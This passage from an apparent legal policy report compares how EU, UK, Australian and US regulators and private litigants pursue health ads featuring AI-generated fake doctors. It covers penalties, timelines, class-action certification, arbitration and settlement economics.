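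A joint case by the FTC and California would probably be the best choice, since it could recover the $3 million that the federal rules cover. If California's orders had the same mix as the other orders, state law would add about $400,000 for Californians who bought because of the doctor or in the first year. Buyers in other states who saw only the doctor would still get nothing unless their own attorneys general joined.

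These figures apply only if the company can pay. If it has only $900,000 left, buyers cannot receive more than that under any procedure. A rule claim that led a court to freeze the account in the first week would then be worth more to them than an administrative case with a maximum of $4 million.

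## Government action in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

American civil penalties usually depend on how many violations a court counts. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the maximum usually depends on the seller's turnover. Australian law sets a fixed maximum of A$50 million, and a judge decides how much of it a seller should pay.

### National authorities and the European network

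Every EU country enforces the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in its own way. Italy's competition authority decides cases itself and can fine a company up to €10 million for an unfair practice within Italy. In Germany, consumer associations and competitors bring most cases through the courts.

A seller in one EU country can easily advertise in the other 26. The Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation therefore links national authorities in a network, described in the European Commission's *Consumer protection cooperation regulation*. If French pensioners complain about a Lithuanian seller, for example, the French authority can ask its Lithuanian counterpart to investigate and stop the ad.

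When a practice harms people in several countries, the authorities can act jointly. They agree on an investigation plan, set out in a common position which practices they consider illegal, and invite the seller to promise changes. They impose penalties only if the seller refuses, offers too little or breaks its promise, and each authority does so under its own national law. That law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the seller's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable.

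This procedure has succeeded against large companies with a reputation to protect. In a joint action over flights cancelled during the pandemic, 15 of 16 airlines agreed to everything the authorities asked for, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Five car rental companies also changed their practices after a joint action.

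A campaign with a fake doctor is a much worse fit for the network. Authorities told the Commission that the alerts they receive from other countries sometimes lack even the trader's name, and the trader behind such an ad is often unknown. Authorities with few staff answer slowly, so their information may be out of date when it arrives. Some said the network had too few IT and AI specialists. Others had trouble taking down websites, especially when the trader was outside the EU, and some seemed reluctant to pursue such traders at all.

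A joint action can take months or years from its start to the final check that a trader has kept its promises. Authorities and consumer groups complained that the procedure is too rigid for short-lived advertising campaigns and supported a fast track for clear-cut cases. An ad with an invented doctor would suit a fast track, since checking a medical register takes little time.

As of July 2024, no joint action had led to a penalty, because the authorities preferred negotiated promises. That was reasonable with the airlines, which gave passengers cash for unused vouchers. But a seller who can quickly open a new advertising account loses nothing by promising to stop using one fictional cardiologist in its advertisements.

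Consumer groups and retailers both criticise the present system. Euroconsumers' *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) describes identical practices that led to three different national outcomes. EuroCommerce (2026) reports retailers' complaints that sellers who break the rules often move to another country when one authority acts. The network does not appear to have announced a joint action about AI-generated people in ads.

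### The November 2026 package

The article *The age of consumer law enforcement in the European Union* anticipated a revision of the CPC Regulation in late 2023. The Commission proposed both a revision and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but neither is law yet.

The two proposals depend on each other. The European Commission currently coordinates joint actions but cannot enforce consumer law directly, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The Commission calls the change from a directive to a regulation a "legal precondition" for central enforcement.

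Under the proposals, the Commission could investigate the largest cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities would still handle the other cases, with deadlines for the main steps and a better way to coordinate penalties. The minimum level at which countries must set their maximum fines would not change. Sellers outside the EU would have to appoint a representative inside it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, breaking one of the new digital rules would also automatically count as unfair, as using a blacklisted practice already does.

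The Commission's power would cover only "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under current law, this means a practice that harms or is likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps that definition, a campaign would have to reach 18 countries with a combined population of about 300 million. National authorities would still handle a campaign that cheated people in eight countries, however much money the victims lost.

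The Commission expects the package to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, as EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports. That estimate also covers hidden fees, subscription traps and much else, so it is a poor measure of the benefit of acting against fake doctors. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. Since the Parliament and Council must first agree on a text, a fine under the Act is unlikely before late 2028.

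Scholars broadly support the change but doubt some of the details. Sibony and colleagues think a regulation may reduce differences between countries and help cross-border enforcement, particularly if the CPC reform also passes. They also welcome giving the Commission power to add practices to the blacklist without a new law. But the power covers only digital practices, and they argue it should extend to the whole list. If the Commission used it to blacklist an invented doctor in a Facebook video, the same doctor in a printed leaflet could fall outside the ban.

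The technology industry's main complaint is overlapping regulation. CCIA predicts an "enforcement maze" in which consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities oversee similar practices under different laws. It says authorities have yet to enforce the existing rules consistently and wants them to do that first, partly through the CPC reform.

The laws do overlap. An ad that shows an unlabelled AI-generated cardiologist to people because of their health data could concern all three kinds of authority, and each might wait for another to act. A company that designs apps or personalises prices could also face three interpretations of one feature. The complaint about overlap is much less persuasive as a defence of fake doctors, because a seller can comply with all these laws by not using fake doctors. The evidence from the CPC network also suggests that slow procedures and the lack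 of fines hinder action against these ads more than gaps in the law do, so the less publicised CPC revision may matter more than the Digital Fairness Act.

### The UK consumer authority's first fines

Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to find a company in breach of consumer law, fine it and order compensation without going to court, as White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* explains. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets the maximum fine at 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher.

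Earlier cases usually ended in promises that carried no punishment for past conduct, according to Mondaq's *Consumer law*. If a company resisted, the CMA had to seek a court order. The High Court refused one against the mattress seller Emma Sleep over its advertised discounts, according to Osborne Clarke's *ASA challenges unsubstantiated green claims in travel ads*.

The AA, which owns two driving schools, received the first fine for breaking consumer law under the new system. The CMA found that the schools had left a mandatory fee out of the initial price shown to more than 80,000 learners. It opened the case on 17 November 2025 and, according to DLA Piper's *The AA agrees a fine in the first CMA consumer protection enforcement* (2026), issued its final decision on 15 April 2026. The AA admitted the breach early, which cut its fine by 40%, from £7 million to £4.2 million, according to CMS's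 *AA receives a juggernaut sized fine from the CMA*. It also agreed not to appeal.

The CMA reached two more settlements in June 2026. The appliance retailer Marks Electrical had used pre-ticked boxes to sell paid extras, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA settles with Marks Electrical over investigation*. Young (2026) reports in *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down* that the ticket seller had hidden mandatory fees.

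| Company | Time from opening to decision | Fine | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Five months | £4.2 million | More than £760,000 |
| Marks Electrical | Seven months | £720,000 | About £600,000 to nearly 40,000 customers |
| StubHub | Seven months | Nearly £900,000 | To more than 50,000 customers |

These are fast results for a public authority, but all three companies were easy to find and chose to settle. Euro Car Parks was also easy to find, but it ignored seven attempts to contact it over three months, including a letter hand-delivered by a CMA employee. It began to respond only when the CMA issued a provisional notice, according to A&O Shearman's *CMA issues first fine under new direct consumer enforcement powers*. The CMA fined it £473,000 for not responding. Bristows' *The UK Competition and Markets Authority announces its first ever fine* adds that the CMA rejected the excuse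 that its notices had been mistaken for a scam. A supplement seller with a rented mailbox could delay a case longer and might never pay.

By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that since April the CMA had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. None of the cases Cochrane names is about AI-generated advertising. The closest are five unfinished investigations into potentially misleading reviews, involving companies such as Autotrader and Just Eat. If the CMA finds breaches there, its reasoning could help in a case about invented patients.

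The CMA may also be able to find such ads by itself. It used AI agents to check large numbers of online purchasing journeys for the cases it opened in November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumers Act (DMCCA)*. Similar software could follow a health ad from the fake doctor to the checkout and save each step as evidence.

### The Advertising Standards Authority

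Most British complaints about a particular ad go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the industry's own codes. In 2025 it resolved over 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads, and its work led advertisers to change or remove 22,383 ads, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) no longer relies on complaints alone. According to its *Active Ad Monitoring system*, the ASA collects ads from social media, search engines and websites, AI models flag those that may break the rules, and staff decide what to do. The system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* attributes 68 formal rulings to the system, or 23% of all those the ASA published. The number of ads scanned does not indicate how many illegal ads the system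 missed.

Complaints about AI-generated ads grew in 2025, according to GALA's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025*. The ASA applies the same rules to these ads as to any other. On 25 March 2026, for example, it ruled that a paid Meta ad for a robotic puppy was misleading. The ad showed the puppy, which supposedly looked so real that it had fooled a vet, walking around the house. Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* reports that 22 people complained about the ad and that the seller was UAB CommerceCore.

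Osborne Clarke explains that the ad appeared to show real or AI-generated puppies instead of the toy. The ASA did not have to establish which they were, because the ad was misleading either way without adequate evidence from the seller that its toy looked and behaved like a dog.

Health ads have been a priority for the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). In December 2025 it ruled against several companies that made medical claims for products without the necessary authorisation, according to CMS's *Wellness brands under scrutiny*. In 2026 it upheld a challenge to a Facebook ad for a "GLP-1 Patch" addressed to breastfeeding mothers who wanted to lose weight but could not use injections. Aesthetics Journal's *ASA issues ruling against Kind Patches advert* describes the product as a supplement patch. In *Glow Up LLC*, the ASA ruled against ads for an app that uses AI to rate and improve people's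 looks. One of the ads showed a tired teenage boy. The ASA works on financial ads with the Financial Conduct Authority, which has legal powers over them.

Formal rulings are slow compared with how long an online ad runs. The ASA's *Bioidentical Hormone Therapy Ltd* ruling concerned Facebook ads for hormone treatment that appeared in January 2026. One told tired men that their doctor had not tested them thoroughly enough. The ASA published a related ruling on 26 August, about seven months later.

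The ASA also cannot fine anyone or order refunds. It publishes its rulings, asks platforms to remove ads and can refer an advertiser that refuses to comply to Trading Standards, the local consumer authorities. Bad publicity and lost advertising space can be serious for an established brand, but they may not deter a seller that changes its name every few months. For outright scams, the ASA has a quicker procedure of alerting platforms directly. It issued 169 such alerts in 2025, according to its *2025 objectives and KPIs*.

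### Court penalties in Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has to ask a court to impose a penalty. The general ban on misleading conduct carries no penalty, so the ACCC relies on more specific bans, such as those on false claims about a product's benefits and on false testimonials. The testimonial rule is unusually helpful to the ACCC because the court treats a challenged testimonial as misleading unless there is evidence to the contrary. A seller would struggle to produce that evidence if the patient giving the testimonial was generated with AI.

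For a company, the maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine that benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's turnover connected with Australia during the breach. For an individual, the maximum is A$2.5 million. When setting the penalty, the judge considers the harm, the company's size and whether it acted deliberately.

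In September 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered Optus, one of the country's largest phone companies, to pay A$100 million for its treatment of more than 400 customers. Sales staff had pressed people to take phones and contracts they did not want or could not afford. Many had a disability, little money or limited English. The case concerned unconscionable conduct, which is behaviour so unfair that it offends good conscience. It carries the same maximum penalties as misleading advertising. Optus admitted the conduct, and the court made its order about 11 months after the ACCC sued.

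In 2015 the ACCC sued the Phoenix Institute, a training college, over conduct that included misleading vulnerable people. The college's recruiters had signed them up for online diplomas and led them to believe the courses were free, when in fact they were taking on debt to the government. In 2023 the Federal Court ordered the college and its marketing company to pay A$438 million, but both had become insolvent long before.

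The ACCC also has faster tools. It can demand the evidence behind an advertiser's claim, issue an infringement notice for a modest sum, or name a business in a public warning. In July 2025 it published warnings about four "ghost stores", online shops that allegedly posed as local businesses. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial ads, warned 18 social media personalities in June 2025 over suspected unlawful financial promotion. Neither regulator appears to have won a penalty over an AI-generated person in an ad.

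### One fake-doctor ad in three legal systems

Suppose a company advertises joint capsules throughout the EU, the UK and Australia with a video in which an invented doctor says the capsules repair cartilage. The company makes half its sales in the EU, a quarter in the UK and a quarter in Australia.

An authority might not have to prove that the doctor is fake, because the ad would be illegal in all three places even with a real one. EU law on health claims for food, which includes supplements, bans claims that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation, and the ASA's code contains the same ban. Australia regulates most such capsules as medicines and does not allow health practitioners to endorse them in ads to the public.

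The table shows the maximum penalties for three sizes of seller. Turnover is worldwide and in the local currency, with no exchange rates applied. The EU figures for joint action are the lowest maximum that national law can set, and some countries may set a higher one.

| Procedure | Likely time | Turnover of 400 million | Turnover of 2 million | Turnover of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU joint action | Months or years | €8 million | €40,000 | €1,000 |
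| Commission case, as proposed | Not yet known | €24 million | €120,000 | €3,000 |
| CMA decision | Five to seven months if the seller settles | £40 million | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| ASA ruling | About seven months in the hormone case | None | None | None |
| Australian court case | About a year if the seller admits the breach, possibly many years if not | A$50 million or more | A$50 million | A$50 million |

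A fine of 4% takes the same share of turnover from a large company as from a small one, but it does not deter them equally. If a supermarket chain ran one campaign with a fake doctor, 4% of its entire turnover would probably be far more than the campaign earned. A company that sells only these capsules gets all its revenue from advertising with the fake doctor. If the company with a turnover of 2 million keeps a fifth of its €1 million in EU sales as profit, it earns €200,000 there and would still have €160,000 after the €40,000 fine, unless an authority also made it refund buyers. If it expected a one-in-five chance of being caught, it would count the fine as an expected loss of €8,000 when deciding whether to run the ad.

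The maximum fine can be even lower for a new company, which has had little time to build up turnover. An owner can also lower the maximum by dividing the business among several companies, although an authority may be able to show that they are really one. The EU's alternative maximum of at least €2 million helps when there are no turnover figures, but it means that the seller in the example could face a maximum 50 times as high if it kept no accounts. That is a sensible way to deal with sellers who hide their revenue, provided they have €2 million to pay.

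In Britain, the maximum fine is always at least £300,000, which avoids much of this problem. That is 15% of the middle company's turnover and six times the turnover of the smallest. But in the seven months that the CMA might need, the middle company would sell another £290,000 worth of capsules in Britain, almost as much as the largest fine it could face. The CMA would also have to choose this seller over better-known companies with far more customers, and at 20 investigations in 18 months, it can pursue only a few companies.

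Australia's maximum penalty is high enough to deter any seller that has assets or wants to stay in business there. For the smallest company in the table, the maximum is a thousand times turnover, so no judge would impose a penalty close to it, and the Phoenix case shows that a company may be unable to pay what a court orders. A seller with no office, staff or bank account in Australia might ignore the judgment.

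Someone who wants to protect buyers from the middle company should therefore ask for several things at once. In the EU, a complaint to the authority in the seller's home country is likely to work sooner than a joint action, because that authority can reach the company and its bank. In Britain, the ASA can press for the ad's removal while the CMA considers whether to pursue refunds. In Australia, a public warning naming the website could reach buyers long before the ACCC is ready to sue.

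## Class actions and other private lawsuits

Buyers can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, but few would hire a lawyer over a $60 bottle of joint capsules. In an American class action, one buyer can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the lawyers are usually paid only if they win or settle. Competitors can also sue, under a different law and with evidence that buyers do not have.

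### Four pending cases

Buyers sued Hims & Hers in federal court in Illinois in February 2026. According to ClassAction.org's *Hims & Hers Lawsuit Says Compounded Semaglutide Does Not Have Same Active Ingredient*, they allege that its websites falsely describe its compounded semaglutide as having the same active ingredients as Ozempic and Wegovy. Novo Nordisk uses yeast to make the semaglutide in those drugs. Hims & Hers allegedly sells a cheaper synthetic version that also contains faulty peptides, with amino acids missing or added. The buyers want to represent everyone in the United States who bought the company's version. This case is separate from the government's privacy suit against the company.

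Darby Day of North Carolina paid $279.99 on Medvi's website in October 2025 for a month's supply of tirzepatide tablets. In *Day v. OpenLoop Health Inc* (2025), he alleges that the tablets could never work because the body does not properly absorb the drug in that form. He is suing the supplier OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx, not Medvi, which he describes as one of dozens of nearly identical storefronts with OpenLoop behind them. Two of these sites allegedly listed doctors with the same names but different faces. The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* reports their arguments that pharmacies may compound the drug without FDA approval and that Day is simply a dissatisfied customer. Day's lawyers have brought a similar case in Pennsylvania, *Freeland v. Foothills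 Pharmacy* (2026).

Dallas James sued Medvi in California in March 2026 over spam that its affiliate marketers allegedly sent. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes one email from "Medvi" that came from a domain of random letters and gave its address as "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA". At least 100,000 people are involved, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees*.

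In the newest of the four lawsuits, filed in California in August 2026, Alicyn Cathey sued Ledisa, which sold "GLP-1 Patches". She alleges that the patches contained no GLP-1, only ingredients such as berberine and cinnamon, and that she bought them only because of the name. PPC Land reports that Ledisa had already renamed the product "Berberine Patches" and had not yet responded to the suit.

No court appears to have certified a class in any of these cases. The rules on class actions help explain why none of them depends on proving that AI made an ad.

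### Choosing a law

Buyers normally sue under a state's consumer law, because only the government can enforce the FTC Act and the FTC's rule on fake reviews. What they have to prove depends on which law they choose.

| Law | Must buyers have relied on the ad? | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| California's consumer laws | The named buyer must have; a court can often infer it for the others if the claim was important and all of them saw it | Refunds, and in some cases damages |
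| New York's consumer laws | No, but the deception must have caused a loss | The actual loss, or a fixed $50 or $500 if that is more |
| California's anti-spam law | No | Up to $1,000 per email |
| RICO, the federal racketeering law | Not always, but the fraud must have caused the loss | Three times the loss |

Cathey chose California law. One of the state's laws requires a buyer to send a company a formal demand to correct its conduct before claiming damages under that law. Cathey's lawyers sent Ledisa this demand, and for now she seeks only an injunction under that law.

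Representing buyers nationwide is harder because state laws differ and a judge may refuse to apply one state's law to everyone. Day therefore proposes several alternatives: RICO for all American buyers, North Carolina law for buyers there, and similar consumer laws for buyers in 14 states. RICO avoids the differences between states, but Day must prove a pattern of fraud by people working together, which is much more than an ordinary consumer claim requires.

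Whether a law requires each buyer to prove reliance on an ad matters more when the ads are AI-generated. When buyers have seen different ads, a law without that requirement removes one of the main differences between their claims.

### Surviving the first motions

A buyer who alleges fraud in federal court must say who made the false statement, what it was, and when and where it appeared. This is much harder for a video that the buyer saw once on a phone three months ago than for a product label. The buyer may not know whether the seller or an affiliate posted the video, and the seller may have since replaced it with another version.

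Lawyers can reduce this problem by focusing on something that stayed the same. Alston & Bird's *For Your Consumption* (2026) describes a case against Target over dog food labelled as having no artificial preservatives. The court accepted a range of purchase dates because the claim appeared on the packaging of the whole product line. Cathey's lawyers likewise used evidence they could collect without Ledisa's help: the product page, a photograph of the packaging, three dated Instagram posts and eight customer complaints.

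Private plaintiffs must also allege that an advertising claim is false, at least in California, where only public authorities can sue merely because a seller has no evidence for it. Day therefore alleges that the tablets cannot work, not just that nobody tested them.

A label can also help the seller. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a case against the vitamin gummy seller Grüns over its claims of "complete" nutrition. The law professor Tushnet (2026), in *“complete nutrition” claims for supplements are obviously untrue*, explains that the judge found the claims so unbelievable that buyers should have checked the ingredient list. Ledisa could make the same argument, since its list did not include GLP-1. Cathey could reply that "GLP-1 Patches" is a specific statement about the contents and that few buyers know which ingredients count as GLP-1.

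Buyers must also have standing, which in federal court means that the deception caused them concrete harm. In 2026 a judge in Colorado dismissed a case about the marketing of embryo tests because no patient claimed that her own test had been inaccurate, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. Someone who paid for useless tablets has an obvious loss. But if a buyer got decent vitamins on the recommendation of an invented doctor, she would have to find out that the doctor was fake and then claim that she would otherwise have paid less or bought nothing.

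Day stopped taking the tablets after just over a week, although the label told him to take half a tablet a day for the first two weeks. The defendants may argue that he stopped too early to know whether the tablets worked. His stopping early will not matter if he proves that the drug cannot work in this form.

### Arbitration

Many online sellers' terms send every dispute to a private arbitrator and ban class actions. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law generally makes such terms enforceable, even if state law would protect class actions. Valid terms can therefore end a class action before a court considers whether the ad was unlawful.

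The seller must show that buyers agreed to the arbitration clause. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one because the website mentioned its terms only in tiny grey print, and clicking "continue" did not clearly show agreement. If software tests many checkout pages, some buyers may have seen a clear notice and others a hidden one. The seller could then send the first group to arbitration and argue that the remaining class is too small.

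A supplier that is not named in the terms may find it harder to rely on them, which could be one reason to sue OpenLoop and not Medvi. Courts sometimes let an unnamed supplier rely on the terms, for example when the buyer's claim depends on the contract with the seller.

Buyers can also file thousands of arbitration claims at once. The company's terms usually require it to pay a fee for each one, so the total can pressure a large company to settle. A seller with little money may refuse to pay the fees.

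### Certifying a class when the ads differ

A judge must certify the class before one case can decide the claims of many buyers. In a claim for money, the main test is usually whether the questions that all buyers share matter more than those each buyer would have to answer separately. Whether tirzepatide tablets can work is a shared question, but whether a buyer saw the cardiologist may need a separate answer for each of 100,000 people.

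Car buyers faced this problem in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), a case about ads for an automatic braking system. A federal appeals court overturned the certification of a national class, partly because it would not presume that buyers had relied on the ads. Honda's advertising had been limited, so many buyers had probably never seen the claims.

AI gives sellers a stronger version of Honda's argument. Suppose a company sells capsules to 100,000 people with 5,000 versions of an ad. Of those buyers, 60,000 saw ads with an invented cardiologist, 25,000 saw ads with an invented patient, and 15,000 found the product through a search. If all the buyers sued as a class over the cardiologist, the class would include 40,000 people who never saw him.

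One answer is that the versions share a core message. The ads linked to Kilo showed "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman" with at least 40 different faces, but every ad that quoted her conveyed that a real endocrinologist had spoken. AI-generated ads may leave better evidence of a common message than ads written by people. Ambrosia's job listing mentioned preset scripts, and a single script or prompt used for 500 videos would show what they were all meant to convey.

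Another answer is to base the case on something every buyer had to encounter. The table below shows how this affects the class in the example, assuming the seller uses one landing page and one label.

| Where the false claim appears | Buyers who saw it | Chance of certification |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a video | Perhaps 20 | Poor, because the group is so small |
| All ads with the cardiologist | 60,000 | Uncertain; the lawyers must identify these buyers |
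| The landing page where everyone orders | 100,000 | Good if the page did not change |
| The bottle | 100,000 | Good, especially if buyers could see a picture of it before ordering |

The disadvantage is that the landing page may be less deceptive than the ad. If the fake cardiologist appears only on TikTok and the page just describes the ingredients, a case about the page leaves out the main deception. The seller could also point to a disclaimer on the page, such as Medvi's statement about actors and AI.

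Class actions are also easier to bring under state laws that do not require buyers to prove reliance. In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition* (2024), New York buyers of Joint Juice, a drink sold to people with joint pain, won at trial, and the appeals court upheld the class. The test under New York law is whether the marketing would mislead a reasonable consumer, and the packaging promised everyone the same benefit, so it did not matter which ad each buyer remembered. In April 2026, an appeals court approved California and New York classes in a case against Bayer, despite objections about reliance and uninjured buyers, according to Alston & Bird.

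Judges do not always accept these arguments. The January issue of Alston & Bird's digest describes a failed attempt to certify a class of Californians who had bought sweeteners marketed as suitable for diabetics. The class included people without diabetes, and the judge thought the claim could not have deceived or harmed them in the same way as diabetics. Other cases about vulnerable consumers could face a similar problem. If software shows one ad to people with diabetes and another to people with arthritis, the targeting may help an authority prove deception, but it also splits the buyers into groups with different complaints.

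The lawyers could then propose a separate subclass for each group, but they would need the seller's records to sort buyers into them. Online sellers often record which ad led to each order, so personalisation can make buyers easier to sort than they were with television advertising. But the record usually shows only the last ad someone clicked. A buyer who watched the cardiologist ad on Monday and ordered through a search on Tuesday would appear to have seen no ad.

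Thousands of ad variants therefore do not rule out a class action, but they influence what lawyers sue over. A case about a worthless product with one misleading label is much safer than one about a mediocre product advertised with a different fake doctor for each audience. The OpenLoop, Ledisa and Hims & Hers cases all concern the product itself, and the invented people are at most supporting evidence.

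### Calculating the loss

If a product was useless, each buyer can claim the full price. If it had some value, the buyers have to work out how much extra they paid because of the false claim. Experts often estimate this with conjoint analysis, a survey in which people choose between imaginary products with different features and prices. If the survey showed that people would pay $60 for a bottle of capsules recommended by a cardiologist and $48 for the same bottle without the recommendation, the loss would be $12 a bottle.

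This method works better for a label than for a changing set of ads. The survey would have to represent the many versions of the cardiologist, and the seller may have charged everyone the same price, including people who never saw him. Companies also dispute the method. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Sazerac Co. Inc. v. Myers* (2026), about a case still pending in a federal appeals court, says the trial judge accepted a conjoint analysis without proper scrutiny. The seller's own tests can measure how many more people bought because of the cardiologist, but not how much more they would pay.

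When a law sets fixed damages, courts don't have to calculate each buyer's loss. The Joint Juice buyers had lost about $1.5 million on 166,249 purchases. New York's fixed damages came to $550 per purchase, or about $91 million. The trial judge thought this was excessive and awarded $50 per purchase, about $8.3 million. The appeals court told him to reconsider even that, because a total far out of proportion to the harm can be unconstitutional. Fixed damages are therefore a strong bargaining tool, but buyers can't count on receiving the full amount.

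### Why spam cases are easier

California's anti-spam law bans emails with forged sender details or misleading subject lines. A recipient can claim $1,000 per email without having bought or believed anything. According to Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam* (2025), plaintiffs' lawyers argue that an advertiser is liable even if an affiliate sent the email without the advertiser's knowledge. The maximum falls to $100 if the advertiser proves it had good procedures to prevent such emails.

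Emails also provide better evidence, because they stay in the inbox with their date, subject line and technical details, whereas a TikTok video may disappear. A plaintiff doesn't need a clinical expert to show that a sender's address is fake. In a false-advertising case over the same product, James might have to prove that he saw a particular claim, that it was false, that it influenced him and that it cost him money.

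However, the law caps damages at $1 million per "incident", which covers all copies of an email with substantially similar content. If Medvi's affiliates had sent one message to 100,000 people, damages of $1,000 each would total $100 million, but the cap would reduce that to $1 million, or $10 each. If AI had written 50 substantially different messages and each had gone to 2,000 people, there would be 50 incidents and a maximum of $50 million. So varied messages, which make a false-advertising class harder to certify, could make a spam case more valuable. A defendant would reply that AI-written variations on one sales pitch are still substantially similar.

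*California's Anti-Spam law takes center stage* (Berlinger and Correa, 2026) describes a surge of class actions under the state's anti-spam law. Washington State has a similar law. *Gay v Diff complaint* (2026) claims that a misleading subject line automatically violates Washington's consumer law.

A federal law overrides state rules on commercial email unless they concern falsity or deception, so a recipient cannot sue just because an email was unwanted. The state rules also don't help someone who saw a false claim in a video rather than an email.

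James still has to connect the emails to Medvi, and another lawsuit may help him. The Offer, an affiliate marketing company, sued Medvi over two unpaid invoices totalling about $1.06 million. According to Keeler, The Offer says it brought Medvi tens of millions of dollars in revenue a month, and its filings describe the tracking and payments in detail. The filings show how Medvi paid for customers, but they don't show that The Offer sent the emails to James. Medvi's founder, Matthew Gallagher, told the court under oath that the company had the money and chose not to pay. In March 2026 the judge let The Offer secure the debt against the assets of Medvi and Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed it.

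### What a settlement pays

Most certified class actions settle, and a judge must approve the terms. Buyers often have to submit a claim to receive anything. In a 2019 study of about 150 consumer class actions, FTC staff found that the median claims rate was 9%. When they gave larger settlements more weight, the average was 4%. Notices by email produced lower rates than notices by post. Facebook's $725 million privacy settlement, approved in 2023, drew about 28 million claims, roughly a tenth of the number that could have been filed, and some were invalid.

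Suppose 100,000 people each paid $60 for capsules, so the seller took in $6 million. The seller settles for $1.5 million. The lawyers receive 25%, or $375,000, and another $225,000 goes to notices, administration and other costs. That leaves $900,000 for buyers, each of whom can receive no more than the $60 they paid. The table compares three ways to distribute this money, assuming that 4% of buyers file claims where they have to.

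| | Claims required; the seller gets back what is left | Claims required; a charity gets what is left | Automatic payments to all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who are paid | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Payment to each | $60 | $60 | $9 |
| Total for buyers | $240,000 | $240,000 | $900,000 |
| Lawyers' fee | $375,000 | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Total cost to the seller | $840,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
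| Revenue the seller keeps | $5.16 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |

If buyers have to file claims, the lawyers can earn more than all the buyers combined. At a claims rate of 9%, buyers would receive $540,000, more than the lawyers' fee but only 9% of what all buyers spent.

Whether the seller profits depends on its costs. If it spent $4.8 million on making, shipping and advertising the capsules, its profit before the settlement was $1.2 million. After the settlement, it would have a profit of $360,000 if it got the unclaimed money back, but a loss of $300,000 under the other two arrangements. What happens to unclaimed money can therefore matter more to deterrence than the announced size of the settlement.

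Automatic payments are often practical for products sold online, because the seller has each buyer's email address and payment details. They also help people who would ignore a legal notice or mistake it for a scam. However, $9 is a poor refund for a useless product, though the payment is low mainly because the fund is small.

Judges have become more suspicious of settlements that mostly benefit lawyers. In *Lowery v. Rhapsody* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected a $1.7 million fee in a case where class members had received only about $53,000. But if courts limit fees strictly, lawyers may stop taking cases about cheap products.

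### What competitors can prove

The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a business sue over false advertising that harms its sales or reputation. The business does not have to certify a class, and an arbitration clause in a buyer's contract does not bind it. It can present its own sales figures, scientists and customer surveys in court, which few buyers could do. It can also ask the court to order the advertiser to stop the whole campaign and pay for lost sales.

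| | Buyer in a class action | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to prove | The price paid, or part of it | Lost sales or a damaged reputation |
| Role of the ad | The buyer may have to show that it influenced the purchase | It must have misled customers, not the competitor |
| Thousands of variants | May prevent certification | More to analyse, but no class to certify |
| Who receives the money | Buyers and their lawyers | The competitor |

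Humann's case against Ambrosia Brands is the private suit most directly about AI-generated doctors. Humann sells SuperBeets, which competes with Rosabella's beetroot products. According to 404 Media, Humann alleges that all or nearly all the doctors in the TikTok videos it cites are AI-generated and fictitious, and that their health claims are unfounded. In one video, from June 2025, a supposed doctor in a white coat praises the products. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

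Humann should be able to show that a doctor does not exist. It will probably have more trouble proving that Ambrosia was responsible, which Ambrosia disputes, and that Humann lost anything. A case between the shopping platforms Shein and Temu may clarify how far a company is responsible for its influencers. A judge has allowed Shein to pursue a claim that Temu contributed to false advertising through influencers, and MLex reports that the two sides are now gathering evidence.

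Humann argues that the videos harm it by undermining public confidence in all beet products. That is a weak basis for damages, because a campaign that praises beetroot might also increase SuperBeets' sales. Evidence that customers switched to Rosabella after seeing a fake doctor would be much stronger.

Novo Nordisk's case against Zealthy shows that even a well-funded competitor can fail in court. Zealthy arranges prescriptions for both compounded semaglutide and Novo's approved drugs. Novo alleged that Zealthy misled customers about whether the compounded version was FDA-approved, effective and equivalent to Novo's drugs. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case on 31 July 2026. In *Novo Nordisk A/S v. Zealthy Inc*, Carter (2026) explains why each part of the case failed.

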